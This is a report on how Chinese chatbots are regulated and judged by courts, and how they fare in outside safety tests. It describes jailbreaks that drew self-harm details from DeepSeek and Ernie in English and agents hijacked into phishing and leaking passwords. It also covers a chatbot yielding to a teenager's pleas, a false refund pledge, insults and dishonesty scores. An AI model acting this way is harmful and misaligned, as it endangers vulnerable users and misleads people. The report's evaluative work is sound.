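Without a binding promise, Liang needed to show that the false answer itself had wronged him. Chinese law offers two standards. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Under the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the person who caused the harm pays only if they were at fault. The choice matters because almost any chatbot will sometimes give a false answer, however careful its maker is.

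The court chose the fault rule over strict liability. China's rules classify generative AI as a service, and the court reasoned that a chatbot has no single, fixed purpose and no practical quality test like those used for manufactured goods. It also reasoned that information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, that providers have limited ability to foresee and control each answer, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

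The argument from control is the weakest of these. A provider can't foresee each answer, but it can measure how often its chatbot gets refund rules wrong and reduce the error rate, which a user cannot do. It could also spread the cost of mistakes across millions of customers. If 10,000 people each lose 600 yuan to the same error, they lose 6 million yuan in total, but few will think it worth suing. A rule that makes them bear the loss gives the provider less reason to fix the error.

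A company that had to pay for every mistake might make its chatbot refuse useful questions about travel or tax. Xiao, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, warned of a chilling effect on innovation and told the public to treat chatbots as aids for writing and searching, not as authorities. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomed the judgment but acknowledged scholars disagree sharply about the right standard.

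The court then asked what care the company owed Liang. It described a duty with three parts, which can change as the technology improves.

The strictest part covers content that the law prohibits. Cheng describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as the chatbot generates such content. A false statement about a campus is not in this category.

The company also had to warn users that answers could be wrong. The warning must be easy to notice, and when a question touches on a serious interest, such as personal safety or property, the chatbot should give a specific warning at that moment. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The court treated these notices as evidence that the company had taken care, not as a disclaimer that was enough on its own to free it from responsibility. This may help Shi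 if Doubao's warnings prove hard to notice.

Finally, the company had to use its industry's standard technical measures for making answers reliable. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before writing an answer. The company had used this, and the court thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to check every answer to every possible question. Cheng describes the company's obligation as a duty to make a proper effort, without a guarantee of success.

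The company had therefore met its duty of care. Liang said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and had forced him to spend money checking it, but he produced no evidence of either loss. The court also did not accept that the answer had influenced his application, since he had been arguing with the chatbot about the mistake.

The kind of loss also mattered. Liang claimed only lost money and opportunity, which the law protects less strongly than a person's body, property or reputation. The court said that purely financial loss is not enough to show that the company acted unlawfully, and that the user must also show that it broke its duty of care.

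Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, expects a provider's duty to grow the more it controls the content and earns from it. She advises companies to log incidents and record which warnings they displayed and when. Those records would help a defendant, but a user who saved a few screenshots must prove fault against a company that holds nearly all the technical evidence.

### The refund case under the same test

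Doubao's written pledge probably gives Li no right to 600 yuan. It came from a general assistant, and there is no sign that the operator had agreed to be bound by such statements. It also came after he had cancelled the flight, so it can't have persuaded him to cancel.

His claim over the original answer is stronger than Liang's because he actually paid a fee. The size of his loss is less clear. If 600 yuan was the whole 40 per cent fee, his ticket cost 1,500 yuan and a 5 per cent fee would have been 75 yuan. The answer therefore understated the fee by 525 yuan, not 600.

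But a court would also need to ask what Li would have done if Doubao had given the right figure. If he couldn't travel and had no cheaper option, he would have cancelled anyway and paid the same 600 yuan, so the wrong answer cost him nothing. If the airline would have moved him to another flight for 200 yuan and he would have accepted, the wrong answer cost him 400 yuan. Both scenarios are invented, but Li would need evidence that he had a cheaper option, such as the airline's rules for changing his ticket.

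The outcome could depend on what the refund page showed Li. In the Beijing airline case, the booking site told the passenger before he cancelled that he would get back only 213 of the 1,800 yuan he had paid. If Li's screen also showed the true fee before he confirmed, the operator could argue that he had the right information in time.

The hardest question is whether Doubao's operator was at fault. The user agreement contains a general warning, and a court may not consider a flight refund serious enough to need a special one. Li's best argument is probably that a chatbot cannot give a reliable answer about refund fees without looking up the ticket, because the fees depend on the airline, the fare and the time left before departure. If Li could show that other leading chatbots normally look up the fare rules or send users to the airline, he could argue that Doubao fell below the industry standard.

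On the known facts, the operator would probably win under the Hangzhou test. The result could change if a clear record showed that Doubao told Li not to worry, that the screen displayed no warning, and that Li could have changed the flight cheaply.

### False statements about named people

A false statement about someone else can do more damage than a wrong refund fee, because other people read it. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked his name with a criminal sentence and expulsion from the Communist Party. The AI answer on Baidu's search page then stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe.

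He sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the false claim never fully disappeared, according to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He sued Baidu, seeking deletion of the claim, an apology at the top of its home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress. Baidu replied that hallucinations were unpredictable accidents of an early technology, and that holding a neutral provider like itself liable would be asking too much.

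He won after two rounds of court proceedings. The judges found that the answer clearly identified him and was bound to lower other people's opinion of him, and that Baidu was at fault. They refused financial compensation because the technology was young and Baidu had taken steps to correct the problem. V细河's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) probably describes the same case. It was published a day after 法治网's report and is tagged with the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court.

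Baidu's defence resembled the reasoning that had helped the company in the Hangzhou case, but the facts were worse for Baidu. The law directly protects a lawyer's reputation as a personal interest. Li Xiaoliang had also warned Baidu, so it had a chance to stop later false answers even if nobody could have predicted the first. In June 2026 a Munich court similarly held Google directly liable for false AI answers about others (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

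By September, the lawyer Li Xiaoliang said he had received a written apology, and the AI appeared to be blocking his name, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). Blocking a name is a crude but effective way to stop false statements about a person. It could also hide Li from potential clients who use AI search to find a lawyer.

Courts have held users responsible for publishing an AI's false statements. The Beijing Internet Court decided the best-documented case in March, and China Daily covered it in July 2026. A user had posted a video about a livestreaming host who had died. It claimed that she had relied on pills and alcohol, worked 15 hours a day, and faced pressure from her team to keep streaming after a doctor told her to rest. Her agency sued for 30,000 yuan.

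The user said that an AI had written the script and submitted a screen recording as proof. The recording showed a request for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage viewers to look after their health. The user then asked the AI to add material from online reports. It searched several platforms and revised the text, which the user read out without checking. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), anyone who publishes such a script has a duty to verify it. The user had named no sources and could not show that the claims were true, and viewers had already begun to criticise the agency in the comments.

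The court ordered an apology and some compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) adds that the user had broken the rules by not labeling the video as AI-generated. The recording does not show whether the AI invented the claims or copied them from unreliable articles. This made little difference to the user's liability, but it would matter in a case against the AI's maker.

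Other courts have also held users liable for spreading AI-generated falsehoods. The actress Yang Mi won a case against a man who had used AI to generate false claims about her love life and posted them without checking them. By the end of June he had paid the damages and published handwritten and video apologies, according to 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026). 中国知识产权报's *发布AI生成内容造谣企业，使用者被判侵权* (2026) reported in August that Guangdong's High People's Court and two other bodies had chosen as a model case a ruling against a user who spread AI-generated falsehoods about a company.

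These rulings are reasonable in holding users responsible, since users can check a story before posting it or choose not to post it. But the chatbot's maker may still share the blame in some cases. In the Beijing case, the agency sued the user, so the court did not need to decide what the maker owed.

### Medical advice and insults

None of these judgments concerns a patient who followed bad medical advice, but the Hangzhou court gave some indication of how it would approach such a case. It said services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards and take special measures to protect users. These requirements would apply more clearly to a health app like Ant Afu than to a general assistant that someone asks about a headache.

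A disclaimer that the answers are not professional advice also looks less convincing on an app that people install to get health advice. An injured patient would not face Liang's problem of claiming only financial loss, because the law protects life and health directly.

The claim could still fail on causation. If a chatbot wrongly told a man with chest pain that he could wait until morning, and he had a heart attack overnight, his family would need the conversation, evidence that he stayed at home because of it, and a doctor's opinion that earlier treatment would have helped. If he had already decided not to go to hospital, the bad advice might have made no difference. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers regard it as an open question what extra safeguards a provider owes when a false answer leads to psychological harm or death, especially for children, the elderly and other vulnerable people.

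Abusive replies can hurt people without misleading anyone. In early 2026, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user who had asked for help with code. Tencent apologised, said that no human had written the replies, and described them as a rare malfunction of the model.

Such a user would have trouble winning a defamation case. Li Xiaoliang and the Beijing agency both won because false statements had lowered their standing with other people. Only the user sees an insult in a private chat, unless they post a screenshot. The user could claim for distress instead, but would have to prove that it was serious.

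### When the assistant presses the buttons

In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of a Doubao assistant that could operate the ZTE phone it ran on. If a user asked it to find the best price for a product, it would open one shopping app after another, read the screens and tap the buttons as a person would.

Users soon reported trouble when ByteDance's smartphone assistant operated other companies' apps, such as WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* lists account suspensions, crashes, login failures and privacy concerns. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then disabled some of its functions in financial and gaming apps.

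The companies behind the apps had understandable reasons to be suspicious. Rapid automated tapping can look like fraud or cheating, and an assistant that can read a banking screen can see a lot of private information. The companies may also have had a commercial motive, since people who let an assistant shop for them see fewer advertisements.

The OECD reasonably classes the episode as an incident because people actually lost access to services, but the harm seems to have been modest. The entry mentions no stolen money or mistaken payments and does not estimate how many users had problems. Still, even a short suspension can be a serious nuisance for someone who uses WeChat to talk to family and pay for lunch.

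The Hangzhou approach would be harder to apply to a mistaken payment than to a false statement about a campus. A person can check a wrong answer before acting on it, but may not be able to check a purchase that the assistant completes on its own. The argument that information is rarely dangerous in itself would also be weaker in that case. A provider could reduce the risk by making the user confirm every payment, and a court judging fault would probably consider whether it had done so.

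## How do the chatbots behave when outsiders test them?

Chinese chatbots have mostly responded carefully in the few published tests where a journalist or researcher posed as a suicidal user of the public apps. Larger tests have found many more failures, but they put more pressure on the chatbots and used the underlying models instead of the apps. None of the large tests described here includes Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, so the evidence on how it responds to a crisis comes from one researcher's questions.

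### Crisis response in the apps

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his dark thoughts, gave him detailed advice, and showed him how to word his requests to get around its safeguards, a technique known as jailbreaking.

The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tested whether Chinese chatbots would do the same. That September, one of its researchers, Alex Colville, talked to DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 in Chinese and English through their public apps or websites. His eleven questions began innocently and grew steadily more worrying, and they included the jailbreak that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested to Raine.

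All three chatbots told Colville to seek professional help or talk to someone he trusted as soon as the questions turned dark. They also listed emergency hotlines in China or the United States. None validated the suicidal thoughts. DeepSeek urged him to call, saying "there are people who are trained and waiting to help you".

In Chinese, a rephrased request failed to jailbreak DeepSeek, Ernie or Doubao. In English, the same request worked on DeepSeek and Ernie, but not on Doubao. DeepSeek and Ernie supplied detailed information that could have helped someone harm themselves, then warned the tester to get help if he wanted it for another reason.

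The test shows that three popular apps can recognise a user in distress, and that two of them had a dangerous weakness in English. It gives very little evidence of how often they fail, because Colville does not report repeating any of the conversations. A failure rate of one in ten such conversations in Chinese would be terrible for products with hundreds of millions of users, yet three conversations in a row would still go well 73 per cent of the time. If the chatbots failed in one out of three, all three conversations would still go well 30 per cent of the time.

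Chance could also explain the difference between the languages. If two of the six conversations were bound to fail regardless of language, both failures would be in English one time in five.

Summarizing the test in *Secure Engagements*, Colville goes further and writes that the Chinese chatbots "consistently outperform ChatGPT" in a crisis. But the full article does not report that anyone asked ChatGPT the eleven questions. It compares the Chinese chatbots' replies with passages in a legal complaint. The family's lawyers had picked those passages from months of conversation because they were damning. A fair comparison would have asked all four products the same questions in the same week.

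A month later, Thorbecke (2025) described a similar experiment with DeepSeek in a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI Suicide Problem Knows No Borders*. She tried some of the methods that Raine had reportedly used, including pretending to write fiction. DeepSeek kept urging her to call a hotline. When she said she didn't want to speak to anyone, it acknowledged the feeling, but reminded her that it was an AI without real emotions and suggested she talk to a relative, an old friend, a doctor or a therapist.

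Thorbecke calls the experiment "purely anecdotal" and points out that Raine's months of use may have weakened ChatGPT's safeguards. She doesn't say which language she used. If it was English, DeepSeek resisted her but gave in to Colville. That would be unsurprising, since the same model can answer the same message differently on different days.

### Six Chinese models and a simulated teenager

A much larger test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbot systems. Six were Chinese: versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo, and the M3 model from MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Xingye. The test did not include Doubao, Ernie or Yuanbao. The researchers reached every system through an API, the interface that developers use to connect their own software to a model.

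Twelve American clinicians helped to design the test. They wrote 106 scenarios, each about a troubled 13- to 17-year-old, with an opening message and some facts for the teenager to reveal later. A language model played the teenager, replying to the chatbot in short, casual messages. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios, each with up to 20 exchanges.

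A second language model scored the transcripts against 22 criteria. These cover things a chatbot should do, such as checking for immediate danger when a user hints at suicide, and things it should avoid, such as diagnosing an illness or encouraging the teenager to depend on it.

The researchers ran the conversations both with no special instructions and with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before the conversation. In the system prompt, they told the model that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and direct anyone in danger to emergency help.

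The table shows the share of applicable criteria that each Chinese model failed, with two American models for comparison. The overall rates come from adding the counts that Mock and colleagues report for three areas of risk. One of these areas, "acute harm", includes suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis.

| Model | All criteria, no prompt | All criteria, teen prompt | Acute harm, no prompt | Acute harm, teen prompt |
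|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 32.9% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.2% | 28.8% | 31.4% | 27.2% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 49.1% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.0% | 40.2% | 53.8% | 43.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.9% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 24.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 51.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4% | 35.5% | 56.4% | 34.8% |

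Together, the six Chinese models failed 48.2 per cent of the criteria without the prompt, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other twelve systems, eleven of them American and one French. With the prompt, the rates fell to 31.2 and 21.5 per cent. The Chinese models did somewhat worse on average, but failure rates varied much more within each group than between the two. Without the prompt, Qwen did better than all three of Google's Gemini models and both versions of Grok.

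Qwen's score may make it look better than it is. About 5 per cent of its conversations without the prompt went unscored because a reply was blocked, empty or cut off. The other Chinese models had no such cases. If the blocked conversations were the most dangerous ones, the score leaves out some of the hardest tests. A blocked reply also isn't necessarily safe, since a teenager in crisis who sees an error message gets no help.

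The failure rates look high partly because of how the researchers counted. Each scenario had about nine versions, and a model that failed a criterion in any one of them counted as failing it for the whole scenario. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but Kimi's 54 per cent failure rate isn't the chance that a teenager who opens it will get a harmful reply.

The scoring is fairly reliable. The researchers compared the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, with clinicians on 30 conversations. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of ratings, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement on how well the chatbot had done was more moderate, and the clinicians often disagreed with one another. Comparisons with Claude call for some caution because the judge also scored its own replies and those of another Anthropic model.

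Across all 18 systems, the prompt helped most with emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54 to 15 per cent. When the teenager hinted at suicide without mentioning it, the systems failed to respond properly 52 per cent of the time, with or without the prompt. The Chinese apps that Colville and Thorbecke tested did well when the user's distress was fairly obvious, but neither experiment shows whether the apps would have noticed a vaguer sign.

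Nine of the systems, including all six Chinese ones, save the reasoning they generate before replying, which suggests why they miss hints. This reasoning often mentioned a worrying detail without treating it as a risk. When it identified a risk but did not plan all the steps needed, 58 per cent of replies failed, compared with 14 per cent when it planned them all. The most common reason for leaving out a step was that the teenager had already refused help. Teenagers in trouble commonly refuse at first, so one refusal is a poor reason for a chatbot to stop suggesting a parent, even if stopping may seem respectful.

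### Tests of companion apps

No comparable academic test covers Chinese companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in method. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, consists of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, a language model plays one of six suicidal users and talks to a chatbot through its public interface.

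In one study, researchers tested Replika, three characters on Character.AI, and the general assistants Grok, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but no Chinese product. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. But Grok was about as bad as the companion apps, so a general assistant isn't automatically safer. When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps became more likely to glorify or facilitate it.

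These numbers can't be assumed to hold for Xingye or Maoxiang, which have different makers, rules and filters, but the method would be easy to reuse. The six users already come from a multilingual setting that includes Mandarin, and Liao and colleagues write that others can adapt the test to their own countries.

For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit and asked 20 models, including Chinese models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, to sort them by type of harm. The results help assess whether a company could use such a model to monitor its companion app, but the study didn't test how the models behave as companions. The newspaper reporters' tests are still the best available for Chinese companion apps.

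### Requests for harmful help

A safe chatbot must also refuse to help people who want to hurt others. Most of the outside evidence on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

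CAISI also built agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. This kind of weakness would matter for a product like ByteDance's phone assistant, which CAISI did not test.

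The tester has an obvious interest in the results. It ran the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed American dominance. Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

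The political framing is a better reason to doubt the press release's wording than its measurements. A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to blame on the choice of a few questions, and CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost, but by May 2026 CAISI (2026) had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

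The larger problem is that the 94 per cent figure describes a model from May 2025, which DeepSeek has since replaced several times. CAISI's published summary of its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covers only ability and cost. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, covered ability and political censorship. Neither shows whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

More recent evidence comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu. The results were mixed:

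- On 30 openly malicious hacking requests, GLM-5.2 refused most, even when testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- On 10 longer tasks that involved building a working attack on software, without any openly malicious wording, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.
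- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

GLM-5.2 seems to have been much harder to jailbreak than the 2025 DeepSeek model, although the two evaluations used different requests. The GLM-5.2 results also show how much wording matters. A model may recognise a harmful purpose when it is stated openly but miss the same purpose in a technical task.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated company network. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, and it finished all of them in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards to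 measure their full ability, so the results don't show whether the American products would have refused.

These tests concern people who set out to misuse a model. A pupil who uses Kimi for homework faces no direct danger from its hacking ability, but criminals could use that ability against others, including the pupil's parents.

### Chinese testers and developers

Chinese organisations have found weaknesses too, so rivalry alone can't explain the American results. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, began publishing regular risk scores in 2025. Its first report covered models from 15 developers around the world and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 points across all the tests, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. No Chinese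 family met that mark, and neither did Google's.

Honesty was a problem for developers everywhere. On the MASK benchmark, only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent of those tested scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning that people might lose control of a system. For an ordinary user, it more directly affects whether a chatbot will admit that it cannot, for instance, pay 600 yuan in compensation.

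Concordia AI has a stake in the results because its work depends on people taking severe risks seriously, but it has no apparent reason to make Chinese developers look worse than American ones. The scores cover catastrophic misuse and don't measure how an app treats a lonely 14-year-old.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, also tests models. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, an English-language newsletter on Chinese AI. The other two presumably received a worse rating.

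These ratings are hard to use because most of CAICT's reported results leave out the models' names. CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models, but a parent or a competitor usually can't tell which product did badly. Leaving out the names may make companies more willing to take part, and CAICT works through an industry alliance that needs their cooperation.

Developers' responses have mostly concerned hacking. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said that its next model, GLM-5.3, had new safeguards against malicious requests and that only vetted security partners would get access to its most sensitive abilities, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the company has since released the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, as NIST notes. People who run a downloaded model can remove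 its refusals, so the protection from these restrictions was mostly temporary.

Moonshot seems to have responded as well. In October 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China*, a Concordia AI newsletter, that Kimi was giving less help with cyberattacks. In research that Thorbecke cites, DeepSeek itself agrees with its American critics that openly released models face "more severe jailbreak security challenges" than closed ones.

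### Why the app and the model behave differently

A consumer app is built on a model, whose training makes it more or less willing to refuse. The company then adds a system prompt and may add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and block anything that looks dangerous. Colville and Thorbecke tested the model, system prompt and any filters together. A researcher who uses an API usually gets the model without the app's system prompt, and perhaps without its filters. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model.

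CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek and Kimi models in its comparison from downloaded weights. It tested the American models through their makers' services, with the usual safeguards on. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safety. The comparison is fair for a criminal choosing a tool, who can download the Chinese models without any added filter, but less fair for what ordinary users would see.

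If a model answers 94 of 100 jailbroken requests and its app's filter catches nine in ten of the harmful answers, about nine will reach the user, close to the 8 per cent that CAISI measured for the American models. The filter's success rate here is hypothetical, and a jailbreak that works on the model might also get past the filter. But testing the weights alone can't establish whether DeepSeek's app answers closer to 94 per cent of jailbroken requests or 9 per cent.

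In SAFE-Teen, the teen prompt cut Kimi K3's failure rate from 53.9 to 31.7 per cent without any change to the model. If the Kimi app has a good prompt of its own, the lower figure is probably closer to how the app behaves. DeepSeek improved much less, and its failure rate on acute harm fell only from 31.4 to 27.2 per cent, so a company can't rely on instructions alone to make every model safe.

The added layers can also make a product more dangerous. A companion app's developer may use the system prompt to instruct the model to play a jealous boyfriend or keep the user talking, and a model that behaves well by default may comply. This is why Liao and colleagues insisted on testing public interfaces. The SAFE-Teen results for MiniMax cover the M3 model without a character persona, and a Xingye character running on a MiniMax model could do better or worse.

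SAFE-Teen also ran the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models at their maximum reasoning setting, whereas a free app may use a lower setting or a smaller model. The only model tested at two settings, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, failed 40.1 per cent of criteria with minimal reasoning and 28.9 per cent with a great deal of it. A teenager using a free app could therefore get worse replies than the test suggests.

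### Why language matters

Most of the large safety tests are in English, while most users of Doubao and Yuanbao write in Chinese. If the Chinese versions are more cautious, as Colville found, the English tests exaggerate the danger to people in China. The clinicians behind SAFE-Teen all practise in the United States, and Mock and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

The strongest evidence that language changes these models' behaviour comes from political questions, not safety tests. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. In the earlier DeepSeek evaluation, V3.1 followed misleading party narratives in 12 per cent of Chinese answers and 5 per cent of English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models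 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the difference must come from the model's training rather than a filter in the app.

Something similar may happen with suicide. Developers probably put more effort into teaching a model to refuse in the language most of its users and regulators speak. A model trained on many Chinese examples of a dangerous request may fail to recognise the same request in English. Colville suggests the English versions are less regulated. The app's filters could also rely on lists of Chinese words. Six conversations aren't enough to tell which of these plausible explanations are correct.

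But stricter control in Chinese doesn't necessarily mean better care. The political results show that companies can make a model follow an official line more closely in Chinese. Responding well to a frightened teenager takes more than avoiding a forbidden subject, and a very strictly trained model might end the conversation. Colville's Chinese conversations are reassuring because the chatbots offered hotlines and encouragement instead of just refusing.

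A proper comparison would translate the same scenarios into natural Chinese, including teenage slang, and run each many times in both languages. The translation would need care, because a hint about suicide that an American clinician finds obvious might sound odd in Chinese, and advice to call a school counsellor might be useless to a pupil whose school has none.

### Why long conversations go wrong

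A chatbot has more chances to fail in a long conversation than in reply to a single question. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 18 per cent over 20 replies and 95 per cent over 300. A tester who asks a few questions would therefore probably miss a rare failure that heavy users could see quite soon.

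In practice the replies aren't independent, because each one becomes part of the text the model responds to next. In SAFE-Teen, teenagers who pushed back when the chatbot set a limit were more likely to get past it. Without the teen prompt, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing a mental illness and by 9.7 points for personal advice on medication. When the teenager turned down outside help, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. That increase appeared in 17 of the 18 systems, including at least five of the six Chinese models.

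In one conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked the chatbot to say that it loved them. The chatbot refused, then agreed to say so as part of a pretence, and after more pleading wrote "I love you" without qualification. Each step was small, and a test that stopped after the first refusal would have recorded a pass.

The Chinese newspaper tests found the same pattern in several companion apps. Colville's eleven questions revealed some of this because they built up gradually, but a close relationship with a chatbot involves far more exchanges. Even MIRROR-Eval's 20 turns fit into one evening, while the pupil with four companion accounts had been using her app for two years and nine months. To learn what happens to a user like her, testers would have to return to the same account for weeks, so that the app's memory of earlier conversations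 could affect its replies.

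## What must a company do before launching a chatbot in China?

Before a company launches a public chatbot in China, it must test the underlying model, submit the results to officials and obtain a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It must also label what the chatbot generates. The process makes companies build filters before launch. But the test requires far more questions about political content and discrimination than about users' health, and it is too small to catch rare failures.

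### The 2023 rules

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether directly or through an API. A company that only uses a model in-house is exempt.

Article 4 requires services to uphold socialist core values and bans them from generating incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. It also forbids them from harming other people's physical or mental health or violating their privacy or reputation. Other articles require providers to have a complaints channel and take effective measures to stop children from relying too much on the service. A provider that discovers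 illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

These rules contain no numbers, so a company could not tell how often a model's answers could violate socialist core values before the company was out of compliance. Singer and Sheehan explain that TC260 supplied a test several months later, and companies have worked to its thresholds since then. The clause on children got no such test. Singer and Sheehan call that clause vague and found no follow-up enforcement.

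### From application to filing number

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning roughly that they could shape what many people think or move them to act. A general assistant with millions of users clearly qualifies. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and collects the filing form.
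2. It prepares the documents that the form asks for.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and run a safety test. If the model fails, the company changes it and submits it again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review of its own. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

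"Filing" sounds like a notification, but officials can turn an application down, so in practice it works much like a licence.

The documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the test questions and a list of blocked keywords. The company must also provide test accounts with and without moderation. Officials can therefore compare the model's unmoderated output with what a user would see, whereas outside researchers usually get only one of the two.

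A separate, less demanding filing for the algorithm is due within ten working days of the service's launch. Trial rules in force since March 2026 also require experts to review the ethics of some high-risk AI work, including models that can guide public thinking. A company can skip this review if its filing already covered ethics, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

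An app that calls a model someone else has already filed can go through a simpler process called registration. The developer applies to the local CAC office and does not have to submit a safety assessment report. This seems reasonable for a shopping app that adds a help function, but is harder to justify for a companion app, whose characters may behave much worse than the filed model does by default. The 2026 rules on human-like AI now require a separate assessment for such services.

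Registration, the lighter route, has become more popular than filing. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with the 2024 totals calculated by subtraction.

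| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October, 224 apps or functions registered and 133 services filed. Only one of those 133 was a human-like interaction service. The cumulative totals may include products that have since closed, and many of the products are probably not consumer chatbots. The notice does not include the number of failed applications, so we cannot tell whether the review stops many unsafe products or approves nearly everything after a few corrections.

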